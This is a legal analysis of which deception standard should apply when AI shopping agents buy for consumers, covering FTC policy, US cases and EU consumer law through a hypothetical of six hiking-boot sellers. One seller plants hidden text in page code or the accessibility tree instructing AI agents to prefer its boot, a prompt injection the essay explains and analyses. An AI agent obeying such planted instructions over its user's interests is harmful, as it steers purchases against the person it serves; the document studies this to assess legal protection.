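# What Legal Standard of Reasonableness Should Apply When the Deceived Consumer Is an AI Agent

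## What a deception claim requires and what changes when software does the buying

Consumer protection law forbids sellers from deceiving the people they sell to. Courts and regulators in the United States and Europe decide whether a sales practice is deceptive by asking how an imagined ordinary person would understand it. US law calls this person the reasonable consumer, and EU and UK law use the term average consumer. AI shopping agents, which search, compare and buy for a person, now do some of the work the law expected a human to do, and they make different mistakes than humans do. An agent can read forty pages of sales terms in seconds, but it may also obey an instruction hidden in a web page where no person looking at the page could see it. It is unsettled whether the law should then imagine the human who pays (the user) or the software that chose.

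Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, two law professors, argue in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that advertising rules, disclosure duties and trademark law all rest on the assumption that a person deliberates at some point in the transaction, and that shopping agents may remove that person. But the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that UK consumer law applies whether people or AI make the decisions. Both can be right, because a ban on deception can cover a sale to software without settling what counts as misleading the software or the person using it.

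### The parts of a deception claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces the federal ban on deceptive practices, gives the most compact account of the test. Its Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983) set out three elements that the agency still uses. The FTC (2016) restated them in a later policy statement and, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), did so again in a proposed statement of July 2026 on AI companies.

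A deception claim requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. A representation is a spoken, written or implied claim. An omission leaves out information the buyer needs to avoid being misled by the rest. "Practice" covers other conduct, such as bait-and-switch selling, where the advertised offer was never genuine. Because the standard is "likely" to mislead, the FTC does not have to find anyone who was actually fooled. It usually does not have to prove intent either, although such proof helps because the FTC presumes that a reading of an advertisement is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it.

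The practice must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would respond. It judges a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know, and a "cure" sold to the terminally ill by how it would affect a terminally ill person. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

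Finally, the misleading point must be material, meaning likely to affect what the buyer chooses or does. The FTC presumes materiality for express claims and for matters such as cost, safety and a product's central characteristics. For other claims, it may want evidence, such as a consumer survey or proof that products with the claimed feature sell for more than those without it.

European law is similar. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits practices likely to deceive an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect (Dickinson, 2025, *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*).

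The law judges a claim by how an imagined buyer would read it, rather than how the real one did, partly to be fair to sellers. Some people misread honest claims, and the FTC quotes an old decision about the few who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a bakery were liable for their mistake, it could not safely advertise. Conversely, a practice that would deceive most customers should remain unlawful even if one sharp-eyed customer sees through it, and a regulator should be able to stop an advertisement before complaints arrive. An imagined buyer also avoids a problem of proof, since a disappointed real buyer can always testify to having relied on whatever turned out to be false.

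The imagined buyer also marks where the seller's duty ends and the buyer's begins, and this is the function that agents disrupt most. Sellers must be honest, but buyers, as Dickinson notes, have a matching duty to look after their own interests. The benchmark is therefore partly a description of how people behave and partly a decision about how much care to demand of them. The FTC's version reflects human habits. Reasonable consumers may glance only at the headline, and they often do not read a whole advertisement, so fine print may fail to cure a false impression. They also do not take obvious puffery seriously. Somebody would have to make each of these judgments afresh for software, which can read a whole advertisement with almost no effort and may or may not recognize puffery.

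### How an agent buys

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) uses the UK government's definition, which is an autonomous AI system that performs several steps in sequence, such as browsing the internet or sending emails, to complete a high-level task. In shopping, the user typically makes a request in ordinary language, and the agent, which runs on a large language model, turns it into search terms and limits. The agent then collects offers, reads what it can find about them and ranks them. It either shows the user the top-ranked offer or buys it with a payment method the user has authorised.

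Sellers can influence an agent through what it reads, and agents read in two different ways. Browsing agents open the same web pages as people but may not see the same thing. Google's guidance for site owners, web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites*, lists three views available to an agent: a screenshot, the raw HTML, and the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that the browser prepares for assistive software such as screen readers. Chrome for Developers' *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* calls a well-formed accessibility tree the primary way agents understand a page. *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* (Roselli, 2025) quotes OpenAI's advice that site owners add ARIA tags, which are labels written for assistive software, so that ChatGPT's agent works better in the company's Atlas browser. The seller writes both the text on the screen and these labels, which sighted visitors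 do not normally see.

Other agents read structured data, meaning product facts in fixed fields, instead of the page. OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, the format in which merchants send their catalogues to the company, gives each item a row with a title, a plain-text description, a price, a stock status and links to an image and the product page. Optional fields carry a sale price, the number of reviews, the average star rating and a link to the returns policy. This format leaves less room for persuasive presentation than a sales page does, but the seller still supplies the data, which can be as false as anything else a seller writes.

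The two kinds are already mixing. A feed row links to a web page that the agent may open. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) reports that the e-commerce company Shopify now gives browser agents tools to update a shopper's checkout and place the order after the shopper confirms it.

Agents also differ in whether they ask the user to confirm each purchase or buy alone, within limits the user set beforehand. *AI shopping agents*, by the law firm CMS, gives an example of buying alone: a user asks for a blue men's T-shirt in XL, from any store, for £30 to £40, and the agent pays before the user sees the shirt. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard for payments by agents, makes the same distinction. In its "Human Present" mode, the user sees and approves the final checkout. In "Human Not Present" mode, the user signs a set of constraints,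 the agent assembles a purchase and signs it with its own digital key, and the merchant's software verifies that the purchase fits the constraints. That check confirms the agent's authority to buy but does little to confirm that the seller's claims are true, since a leaking boot at $149 satisfies a $150 cap as well as a sound one does.

So far, shopping agents usually seem to buy only with the user's confirmation. In March 2026, *Agentic AI and consumers* described early agents as able to search, compare and start simple actions with the user's confirmation. Shopify's checkout for AI agents also has the buyer approve the purchase (EconoTimes, *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*, 2026). Enthusiasts have gone further, and CMS notes that users of OpenClaw, a personal agent, increasingly give it a prepaid debit card.

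### Six sellers of hiking boots

Suppose a user tells an agent to find waterproof hiking boots under $150 and buy the best pair. Six sellers have a boot in that price range. Each uses one questionable practice, but its listing is otherwise accurate.

| Seller | What the seller does | What the user sees | What an agent on the web page sees | What an agent using a feed sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky boot | Calls the boot waterproof; it leaks | The claim, on the page or in the agent's summary | The claim | The claim, in the description |
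| Countdown | Shows a timer on a "ten-minute" price that never ends | The timer, but only on opening the page or if the agent mentions it | The timer | Normally nothing |
| Invented price | Says "$149, was $240"; nobody ever paid $240 | The discount, if the agent shows it | The discount | A regular price and a sale price |
| Small print | Sells a boot that is waterproof for about twenty hours of walking, and says so only deep in the terms | The clause, if the user goes looking | The clause, if the agent opens the terms | At most a link to the terms |
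| Fake reviews | Pays for 400 five-star reviews | Stars and texts on the page; perhaps only stars in a summary | Stars and texts | A count and an average |
| Hidden text | Puts a line in the page's code telling AI agents to prefer this boot | Nothing | The line, if the agent reads the code or the accessibility tree | The line, if the seller also puts it in the description |

The leaky boot is the simplest case. "Waterproof" is an express claim about a central characteristic, so materiality is presumed, and neither a person nor a program can test a boot online. A seller can also easily make the false claim in a data feed, where product descriptions may look like the sample in OpenAI's schema, which begins "Waterproof trail shoes". An agent might check the claim against other sources, but if it accepts the claim, it makes the same mistake a sensible person would, and most benchmarks should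 lead to the same result.

The countdown timer is a dark pattern, an interface design that steers buyers into choices they would not otherwise make. Another example, which Dickinson mentions, is a button that lets a shopper decline an offer only by clicking "No Thanks, I Don't Like Saving Money". Such designs exploit haste and embarrassment, and Busch considers it plausible but unproven that agents resist them better than people do. OpenAI's feed schema lists no countdown field, and any sale dates a merchant uploads do not schedule a price change. However, CMS raises the possibility that the company offering the agent could add a false timer to its own request for the user's approval, which would deceive the human user.

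A seller can still list the invented price when product information moves to structured data. The schema requires a sale price to be lower than the regular price and in the same currency, but it has no field for when anyone last paid the regular price. Whether the false price affects the purchase then depends on how the agent ranks products. The $240 makes no difference to an agent that sorts by what the user will pay, but it does influence one that looks for discounts. Materiality, which is a question of psychology for a human buyer, therefore becomes a question of software design.

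Few people would find the twenty-hour clause in the small print, and the law does not expect them to. An agent could find it easily, although a feed agent would have to follow a link first. Bartholomew and Becher, writing in The Regulatory Review, count parsing impenetrable terms among agents' strengths. People have the advantage with fake reviews. A wary shopper might notice that 400 reviews share the same turns of phrase, but OpenAI's feed leaves out the review texts and passes on only the count and the average rating, so an agent relying on the feed has no wording to check.

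The hidden text is a prompt injection, content placed where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It can work because a language model receives the user's request and the seller's page as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should follow. It also depends on how the agent reads the page, since an agent working only from screenshots would miss text that never appears on the screen. A blind shopper whose screen reader speaks the page's labels might hear that text. Busch describes a similar technique for images, in which changes too slight for a person to notice alter what an AI system takes the image to show.

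The FTC defines a material point as one likely to affect a consumer's choice, and explains that this means information important to consumers. For human buyers, a point that affects the choice is nearly always important information too. But a hidden instruction telling AI agents to prefer a boot can decide the purchase without giving a shopper any information about the boot. Busch considers the lack of any EU provision protecting agents themselves from manipulation one of the most urgent gaps in consumer law.

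Busch sees asking the user to confirm a purchase as the user's last chance to catch bad terms or a bad choice by the agent. It is a weak safeguard against these six sellers. The user approves a boot and a price, usually relying on the agent's own summary, and cannot tell from that summary that the boot leaks, that the star ratings were bought or that a hidden line put this pair at the top. A user might look up the $240, but will learn of the twenty-hour clause only if the agent reads and reports it.

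### Benchmark, loss and incentives

A court needs a benchmark for deciding whether the agent's purchase followed from deception. Ceren Canal Aruoba, a consultant quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), asks of shopping by AI, "is the reasonable consumer still the decision maker?" A court could keep the reasonable or average consumer and ask how a person would have understood the same listing. It could adopt a reasonable-agent standard and ask whether an ordinary shopping agent of the kind in use would have been misled. Or it could return to something like the older credulous-consumer standard, which also protected trusting and careless buyers, and extend it to software that is easily misled. The choice matters little for the leaky boot, but it may decide the hidden-text case, because a person shown the same page would have seen nothing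 misleading.

Who bears the loss is a separate question, since a finding of deception against a seller who has vanished does not compensate the buyer. The loss could stay with the user, or move to the seller, to the developer that built or offered the agent, or to a payment provider. Busch finds that EU consumer law gives little specific guidance on how to divide it. Under the rule of imputation, however, the law treats what an agent knows as known to the person it acts for. If that rule covers software, a user whose agent skimmed the twenty-hour clause in the small print and bought the boots anyway may count as having known about it.

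Each answer also affects what developers build. If sellers are liable only for tricks that would fool a careful agent, developers have a reason to offer skeptical agents, which check sellers' claims, ignore sellers' instructions and stop to ask when something looks wrong. Users of cheaper agents, however, go unprotected. If sellers are liable whenever any agent is fooled, users have more protection in law, but developers have less reason to spend money on making agents skeptical. As in the Danish pastry example, an honest bootmaker may also have to answer for a misreading, in this case by software it has never heard of.

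## US statutes and precedent: from the credulous buyer to the reasonable one

Long before software could misread an advertisement, American judges and FTC commissioners disagreed about how much a seller owed to easily fooled buyers. At first, the law protected these buyers almost completely. In 1983 the FTC adopted the reasonable consumer standard instead, over the objections of two of its own commissioners. The reasons for that change matter here because an AI agent that obeys a line of hidden text has more in common with the buyers in the earlier cases than with the reasonable consumer.

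### The trusting and the credulous

The older rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937). Sellers told people that they would get an encyclopedia free and pay only for a loose-leaf service that extended it, at a reduced price. In fact, that price was what the sellers normally charged for both. The Court held that a false statement can deceive the inexperienced even when experts see through it. It also wrote that buyers had no duty to suspect the people they dealt with: "Laws are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious."

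The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, followed this rule with little enthusiasm. In *Book-Of-The-Month Club, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1953), Judge Frank wrote that the encyclopedia decision obliged the court to uphold the FTC's order. He recalled that his court had once warned the agency against "pedantic scrupulosity" and been reversed by the Supreme Court.

The Second Circuit had earlier given the best-known statement of the credulous-consumer standard in *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944). Between 1934 and 1939 the company sold about $1 million worth of Rejuvenescence Cream, a make-up base, with promises of "the petal-like quality and texture of youth". Two doctors testified that nothing known to medicine could make old skin young. The company offered no contrary evidence and kept its formula secret. It argued that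 no straight-thinking person could believe the promise, so nobody could be deceived. The court replied that Congress meant the law to protect ordinary people, a "vast multitude" that included "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". The FTC did not have to produce a disappointed customer, because a "capacity to deceive" was enough.

A seller who hides an instruction in a web page would probably argue, similarly, that no well-built agent would obey it. The 1944 reasoning largely rules out that defence, because a trick that fails on careful buyers may still work on careless ones. But the judges' "vast multitude" consisted of people, and the hidden instruction cannot deceive anyone who reads the page on a screen. The old rule therefore helps the user only if a court counts the agent as a member of the public or considers what the instruction led the user to believe.

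### The limits of credulity

The FTC limited its own protection of gullible buyers in *Heinz W. Kirchner* (1963), the case that produced the Danish pastry remark. The case concerned Swim-Ezy, an inflatable rubber bladder that nervous swimmers wore under their bathing suits. Advertisements called it invisible and promised that it made anyone unsinkable. The commissioners repeated that their job included protecting gullible people, but they thought this principle would become absurd if they applied it without judgment.

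The commissioners therefore read each claim as likely customers would. Someone who buys an "invisible" swimming aid hopes that nobody will notice it, so they took the word to mean inconspicuous and dismissed that charge for lack of proof. They upheld the charge against "unsinkable" because the bladder lifts the hips and can push the head under water, and a non-swimmer who believed the advertisement might walk into deep water. A shopping agent that took "invisible" as a physical property of the product would be making the kind of mistake for which a seller is not liable under *Kirchner*.

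That excuse covers only misreadings by an "insignificant and unrepresentative" part of the audience. People who misread an honest advertisement tend to be few and to have their own reasons, but a shopping agent with a million users could repeat one misreading for all of them. The honest bootmaker could use the excuse for an obscure agent's error, but would find that harder with a popular agent's.

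### The 1983 Statement and the dissent

In 1982 the FTC's chairman, James Miller, proposed that Congress write a definition of deception into the FTC Act. Three of the other commissioners thought this unnecessary. The following year the agency set out its own definition in the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congressman John Dingell. Commissioners Michael Pertschuk and Patricia Bailey dissented.

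The majority presented the Statement as a summary of decided cases, and the Statement's footnotes cite earlier decisions about what consumers could "reasonably" believe. Pertschuk and Bailey attached their own statements and planned to respond separately to the congressional committee's request for a legal analysis.

The new wording favours sellers. In *Charles of the Ritz*, a claim was unlawful if it had the capacity to deceive credulous people. Since 1983, a claim has been unlawful only if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Each change gives sellers a new argument. It is less clear how much protection consumers lost in practice. *Charles of the Ritz* would probably come out the same way today, because the FTC's expert testified that the *average* woman might take the name "Rejuvenescence" literally. The Statement also kept several protections for people whom a simple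 majority test would leave out.

The FTC then adopted the Statement in *Cliffdale Associates, Inc.* (1984), as the Department of Justice recounted in a later brief. The case concerned the Ball-Matic, a valve that was supposed to save petrol. The agency ordered the company to stop claiming that the valve was new and that every vehicle needed one except Volkswagens, diesels and those with fuel injection. Plainly false claims like these would have failed the older test too, so the case did little to show how the two tests differ. Later FTC decisions start from the Statement, and a number of courts have used it for guidance, according to the legal reference work *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*.

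### Whether an agent can be the "consumer"

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws deceptive acts or practices without specifying whom they must deceive. The reasonable consumer test comes from the FTC's Policy Statement on Deception and the cases behind it, and the Statement does not define "consumer". The FTC could therefore extend the test to AI agents through a new statement or a decision, without waiting for Congress. But the consumers in the Statement's examples are all people, and "consumer" most naturally means the agent's user.

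When a practice targets a particular group, the FTC judges it from that group's viewpoint. This rule offers the best argument for considering an AI agent's viewpoint, because a seller who writes text for agents is deliberately targeting them. However, the FTC describes special audiences as subgroups of "the population", which suggests human beings.

Yet in the agency's own examples, the person misled is not always the person who pays. Doctors, one of its special audiences, choose drugs for their patients. The Statement also quotes *Ideal Toy*, a 1964 case about advertisements that exploited the inexperience of children, whose parents usually pay for toys. Like a doctor, an AI agent chooses on someone else's behalf. A court might still decline to extend these examples to software, because doctors and children have beliefs and it is disputed whether software does.

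A more cautious approach would still define the consumer as a human and the audience as people who shop through agents. When an agent presents a boot as the best match, its user presumably believes that the agent picked it for its qualities. The hidden line makes that belief false. Since the FTC considers the whole course of dealing, it could treat the line as a practice that deceives the user, who never saw it, without deciding what the software believed. This approach works best when the user approves the purchase, because a user whose agent buys alone may have no belief about the boot until it arrives.

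A hidden instruction is hard to call material because it gives shoppers no information. But the FTC cites the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the common law, under which a misstatement is also material if its maker knows that the recipient is likely to find it important because of their "peculiarities". Someone who plants instructions for language models is relying on such a peculiarity.

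A practice can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most buyers see through it. With agents, the result may depend on which buyers the court counts. Suppose that 1,000 people buy boots from a site, 100 of them through agents, and a hidden line of text redirects half of those agents. The text has steered 5 percent of all buyers but 50 percent of those who used an agent. The Statement gives no percentage for "significant", but *Kirchner* compares the people misled with the class to whom the seller addressed the claim, which supports using the higher figure for text that only agents read. An honest claim on the visible page is addressed to every buyer, so the lower figure seems right if some agents misread it.

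Counting the deceived consumers is not enough, because the minority must consist of *reasonable* consumers. If an agent counts as a consumer, someone still has to decide whether an agent that follows instructions on strangers' web pages is acting reasonably.

In a 1962 case against the grocery chain Giant Food, the FTC held that a small-print disclaimer did not correct a false impression, because hardly any readers would read it. In 1973 it reached the opposite result for a contest advertisement whose headline may have been misleading, because entrants had to read the text to take part, and the text corrected the headline.

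The boot that is waterproof for about twenty hours of walking falls between these cases. An agent that opens the terms resembles the contest entrant, while a user who sees only "waterproof" in the agent's summary resembles the Giant Food shopper. If a court treated the agent as the consumer, sellers could safely disclose more of a product's drawbacks only in the terms, and users would depend on their agents to pass them on. This is a good reason to be careful about treating the agent as the consumer in every case. A seller who attracts a buyer with a false claim may also break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. The word "waterproof" in a product feed could be such a claim, even if a linked page corrects it.

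The FTC generally allows puffery, meaning boasts that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. In *Kirchner*, it let the company keep saying that Swim-Ezy made poor swimmers *look* like champions, but prohibited the claim that they would *perform* like champions, which might tempt them to swim too far out. Commissioner Anderson dissented from allowing the first claim because he thought that vain customers deserved protection too.

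An agent that ranks boots partly by their descriptions might give weight to "the finest boot ever made" where a person would give it none. The boast is lawful if the law treats the user as the consumer, even when it determines the purchase. Treating the agent as the consumer would make ordinary advertising copy risky for honest sellers. *Wilmington Chemical*, a 1966 FTC decision quoted in the Statement, suggests a way to separate the cases, because it held that statements made in order to deceive prospective buyers are not mere puffing. Under this rule, a seller who filled a listing with superlatives because tests showed that they sway agents would have trouble, but one who wrote the same words to appeal to human readers would not.

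### Checking the receipt

The Seventh Circuit's *Kahn v. Walmart Inc.* (2024) is about how much checking a reasonable buyer has to do. Yoram Kahn bought fifteen items at a Walmart in Niles, Illinois, for $27.69 before tax. His receipt showed that he had been charged more than the shelf price for six of them, a total of $1.89 extra. He sued under Illinois consumer law and similar laws in other states, alleging that such differences bring Walmart hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that the receipt let customers compare the prices and so left "no possibility for deception".

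The appeals court reversed, reasoning that shoppers need not compare their receipts with shelf prices. Walmart hands over the receipt after the customer has paid, too late to affect the purchase. The comparison would also require customers to remember or photograph the shelf price of everything they picked up, check each one at the till, and then find a manager to argue over pennies. "Who does that?" Judge Hamilton asked. He wrote that courts should consider real consumers, who have limited time and memory, instead of the perfectly informed buyer of economic theory. The ruling does not establish that Walmart deceived anyone, because the case was at an early stage, when judges must take the plaintiff's allegations as true.

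The FTC was more trusting of sellers of cheap goods in its 1983 Statement. It wrote that it examines a practice closely before bringing a deception case over inexpensive products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because sellers want their customers to come back. Kahn's allegations show how that incentive can fail, since customers who do not notice an overcharge have no reason to shop elsewhere because of it.

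An agent does not have to deal with a queue or a toddler, and for an online order it could save the listed price and compare it with the charge almost instantly. That would greatly weaken the court's argument about effort. Judge Hamilton also treated reasonable behaviour as a question of fact, on which the parties may offer evidence of what consumers do. If most shoppers one day had software that checked every charge, a retailer could offer that as evidence that a reasonable buyer now checks.

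Courts should be slow to accept this argument. A check after payment comes too late to inform the purchase. An agent that could check every receipt may not do so, because that depends on how the developer built it, and users often cannot tell. The payment protocol described in the previous section would not necessarily help either, because a boot listed at $139 but charged at $149 is still within a $150 limit. In older cases, the Supreme Court refused to make buyers suspect the people they deal with, and the Second Circuit said in *Charles of the Ritz* that the law does not exist to protect experts. A higher standard for everyone would also penalise people who shop without an agent. Lauren Willis, a law professor at Loyola Law School, told Bloomberg Law that consumers should not have to acquire technology to fight the technology of businesses, because in such a contest "the businesses are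 going to win".

A seller may still be liable even if an agent catches the overcharge before paying. Kahn also argued that the shelf prices worked as a bait and switch, and the court accepted that a low advertised price can be deceptive even if the customer discovers the real price at checkout.

The agent's abilities may matter more to Kahn's claim that Walmart's practice was unfair as well as deceptive. Illinois courts consider three factors in judging unfairness, one of which is whether the practice causes a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. The court thought that shoppers at a busy checkout had little choice but to pay. A user whose agent could spot the overcharge and cancel at no cost could avoid the injury more easily, so the same practice might be less unfair to that user even if it remained just as deceptive.

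The court in *Kahn* also reasoned that a retailer that designs its shops around the habits of real shoppers cannot defend itself by assuming ideal ones. By the same logic, a seller who writes text for AI agents should not be able to defend it by saying that a human would not have seen it.

### The buyer who brings the case

Private buyers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so their claims rest on state law. The older kind of claim, common-law fraud, requires that the buyer justifiably relied on the false statement. Courts decide whether reliance was justified by considering the actual buyer's knowledge and ability, so they may expect less of a naive buyer than of an ordinary one, and more of an expert. Buyers generally do not have to investigate a seller's claim, but they cannot justifiably rely on one that they know is false or that is obviously false to them.

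It is hard to say what an agent's user "knows". The user who bought the twenty-hour boot never saw the clause, so was justified in relying on the word "waterproof". But if the law imputes the agent's knowledge to the user, and the agent read the clause, the reliance is much harder to justify. An agent that reads the clause but doesn't report it could therefore leave its user with a weaker fraud claim than an agent that never reads it. The hidden text creates another difficulty, because the user relied on the agent's recommendation, not on the text itself.

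State consumer statutes often require less. The Seventh Circuit listed the elements of a private deception claim under the Illinois statute: a deceptive or unfair practice, an intent that others rely on it, a connection with trade, and actual damage caused by the deception. The seller need not have meant to deceive, so an honest mistake can be enough. The court did not list justified reliance by the buyer as a separate element.

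This structure suits purchases by agents better than fraud law does. The court can judge the listing by its likely effect on reasonable consumers and then ask whether the deception cost this user money. Causation may even be easier to prove than when a person chose the product and has to remember why, because the developer may have kept a record of what the agent read before it chose. Rerunning the purchase without the false claim could show whether the agent would have picked something else, although one run would prove little if the agent's choices vary.

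### When every buyer sees a different offer

Both the FTC's test and the state statutes assume that a court can work out what a typical member of the audience would think. Personalised selling makes this harder. Television and radio audiences heard roughly the same message, but online sellers can divide their customers into small groups and show each group something different. In January 2026 Willis told Bloomberg Law that the standard has been outdated for a long time, and that sellers can now deceive "all these little groups in slightly different ways". Ceren Canal Aruoba, the consultant quoted in the previous section, expects courts to need more evidence, such as consumer surveys, as the groups shrink.

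Dickinson (2024), in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, took nearly the opposite position, arguing that existing law covers online deception but is enforced too little. Reports of online fraud rose from 181,297 in 2019 to 358,882 in 2023, while the FTC pursues a few dozen cases a year. Private suits could fill some of the gap, but some sellers vanish or operate from abroad, and others take too little from each customer to make a suit worthwhile. Some change their web pages so often that customers cannot easily sue as a group, and others have terms that require individual arbitration.

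Kahn supports Dickinson's view, since the court needed no new standard to let the case proceed and the practical obstacle was the size of the loss, $1.89. The targeted-group rule can also handle a good deal of segmentation. For example, a court can judge an offer aimed at anxious new parents by its effect on an ordinary anxious new parent. Willis's criticism is strongest when the group shrinks to one person, because the rule stops working when the group has no ordinary member. The court would then ask what this particular buyer knew and could have noticed, much as it does in a fraud case.

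Shopping agents could reverse some of this fragmentation. Thousands of users with different tastes may send copies of the same agent to a seller's site, and a trick that works on one copy may work on many. The copies will not always behave alike, because each will have different instructions and a different purchase history, but they may still have more in common than their users do.

Legal scholars disagree about whether agents will leave users better protected. Mark Bartholomew, whose work on robot shoppers is discussed in the previous section, told Bloomberg Law that agents could help people avoid tricks such as "trending now" labels and prices ending in 99 cents. Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, worried that people may be more trusting because they see the agent as a helper. He wants consumer law to borrow from securities and labour law, which recognise that people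 need help from third parties, and to ensure that those third parties do help. Willis would rather regulate sellers than give shoppers better tools, and suggests something like a building code for websites, with standard features such as a recognisable cancellation button.

Agents might make deception easier to prove. The FTC accepts expert opinion, consumer testimony, surveys and copy tests, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what they took it to mean. In *Charles of the Ritz* the court let a dermatologist testify about what his patients understood by "rejuvenescence". An investigator could run the same version of an agent hundreds of times on a saved copy of the seller's page, with and without the disputed text, and count how often the purchase changed. Somebody would have to save the page before the seller edited it and the agent before the developer updated it.

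## European and UK law: the average consumer and the 2026 Digital Fairness Act proposal

The European Court of Justice (ECJ), the EU's highest court, adopted the hypothetical "average consumer" as its standard in a 1998 case about eggs. The average consumer resembles the FTC's reasonable consumer. But EU legislators later put the test into a statute that defines "consumer" and the kind of decision a seller must not distort. Those definitions leave less room than American case law for treating software as the deceived party. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed replacing that statute with a Digital Fairness Act. Its rules for AI shopping agents mainly bind the companies that offer the agents, not sellers who try to mislead the agents.

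### Six-grain eggs

Gut Springenheide, a German company, sold eggs in packs labelled "6-Korn", or six-grain. The six cereals made up only 60 percent of the hens' feed, and a slip in each pack praised the feed's effect on the eggs. A food authority thought this misleading and fined the manager. Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked the ECJ whether to judge the label by the expectations of actual buyers, which a court would have to measure, or by those of a hypothetical buyer. If the buyer was hypothetical, it also asked whether that person was careful or casual.

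German courts had long protected the casual buyer, and sometimes banned a claim that misled only 10 or 15 percent of the public. The ECJ instead adopted the standard of an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". It expected judges to decide for themselves, in most cases, what this consumer would expect. They could order a survey if they found the case difficult, and national law would then determine what percentage of misled buyers was enough to ban the claim.

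The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, an EU law that each member state carries out through its own legislation, adopted the average-consumer benchmark. Under its preamble, the test is not statistical, and courts must judge how the average consumer would typically react. The Directive defines a consumer as a natural person acting outside their trade or profession, so an AI agent cannot be one.

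Under the Directive's general ban, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to "materially distort" the economic behaviour of the average consumer whom it reaches or to whom it is addressed. Professional diligence is roughly the care and honesty people can expect of a trader. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so causes a transactional decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made.

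A transactional decision includes whether to buy a product, on what terms, and whether to keep it. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a case about a laptop that a supermarket advertised but customers could not find in the shop, the ECJ included the decision to enter the shop. The requirement serves much the same purpose as materiality in US law. It suits the hidden instruction slightly better, because the EU's general ban covers any conduct that distorts a decision, whether or not it gives the consumer information.

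The diligence condition would help an honest bootmaker whose accurate page confuses a badly built agent, but it does not apply to misleading statements. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel agency had told customers in good faith that only it could offer certain hotels, and the ECJ held that a misleading claim is unfair even if the trader took proper care. The maker of the leaky boot therefore could not defend itself by proving that it had relied on its supplier's waterproofing tests.

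An annex to the Directive lists practices that are always unfair, regardless of how the average consumer would react. They include falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon in order to rush the buyer, and commissioning fake consumer reviews. The list probably covers both the countdown and the 400 paid reviews. A separate EU rule covers the invented $240 by requiring a seller who announces a price cut to state the lowest price of the previous 30 days. None of these rules depends on whether a person or a program was fooled in a particular sale.

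Whether small print corrects a misleading impression still depends on how the average consumer would understand the whole presentation. In *Teekanne* (2015) the ECJ considered a fruit tea whose box showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, although the tea contained no ingredients from either. The court held that even an accurate list of ingredients may fail to correct a false impression given by the rest of the packaging. A product page for boots that says "waterproof" in large type and gives the limit, "twenty hours", deep in the terms has the same problem, at least while the benchmark is a human reader.

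### Who counts as vulnerable

EU law still takes a buyer's credulity into account, but only as an exception. Article 5(3) of the Directive applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, a court judges the practice from the viewpoint of an average member of that group.

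The group must consist of consumers, which an agent is not, even if it seems clearly credulous when it obeys a stranger's web page. The agent's user may be shrewd and skeptical of advertising. A court could call the user credulous for trusting the agent, but this seems strained, because people who follow a navigation app into a traffic jam are not ordinarily considered gullible.

The general ban offers a better route because it has a rule for practices directed at a particular group, whether or not its members are vulnerable. People who shop through agents could be such a group, as they could under the FTC's rule on targeted audiences. The group's average member is careful and well informed but relies on software to read product pages, so a court could still consider how that software behaves.

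### Compass Banca and predictable mistakes

Until *Compass Banca* (2024), it was unclear how much human weakness the average consumer may have. Compass, an Italian lender, offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. Italy's competition authority considered this an aggressive practice because the bank's framing of the two offers could lead people to believe they had to buy the insurance to get the loan. It wanted the bank to leave seven days between signing the two contracts. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, asked the ECJ whether the average consumer was the fully rational actor of classical economics or a person of "bounded rationality", who decides with limited information and can be swayed by framing.

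The ECJ kept its 1998 definition but held that a reasonably careful consumer can still have cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors of judgment. An authority must establish that, in the circumstances, the practice was likely to distort such a consumer's behaviour. Pointing to a bias that psychologists have described is not enough. Offering a loan and insurance together is not unfair in itself.

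Agents also make systematic errors, and the reasoning in *Compass Banca* applies to them in part. The ECJ refused to treat every predictable mistake as carelessness. Likewise, a court that adopted a reasonable-agent standard would not have to assume a flawless agent. It could distinguish errors that even well-built agents make from those that a developer could easily have prevented. Obeying a prompt injection may be an error of the first kind for now, since developers cannot yet fully prevent it, while reading "$1,490" as "$149" would be harder to excuse.

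The analogy between human and agent biases is weaker because agents' biases are less stable. Loss aversion and framing effects have persisted for as long as psychologists have studied them, so a court can rely on research from a decade ago. A developer can remove an agent's bias with a single update, or accidentally introduce another. Evidence about an agent would therefore have to concern the version that made the purchase. This would make the ECJ's demand for proof in the particular circumstances stricter for agents, although rerunning an agent's purchase is far easier than repeating a human decision.

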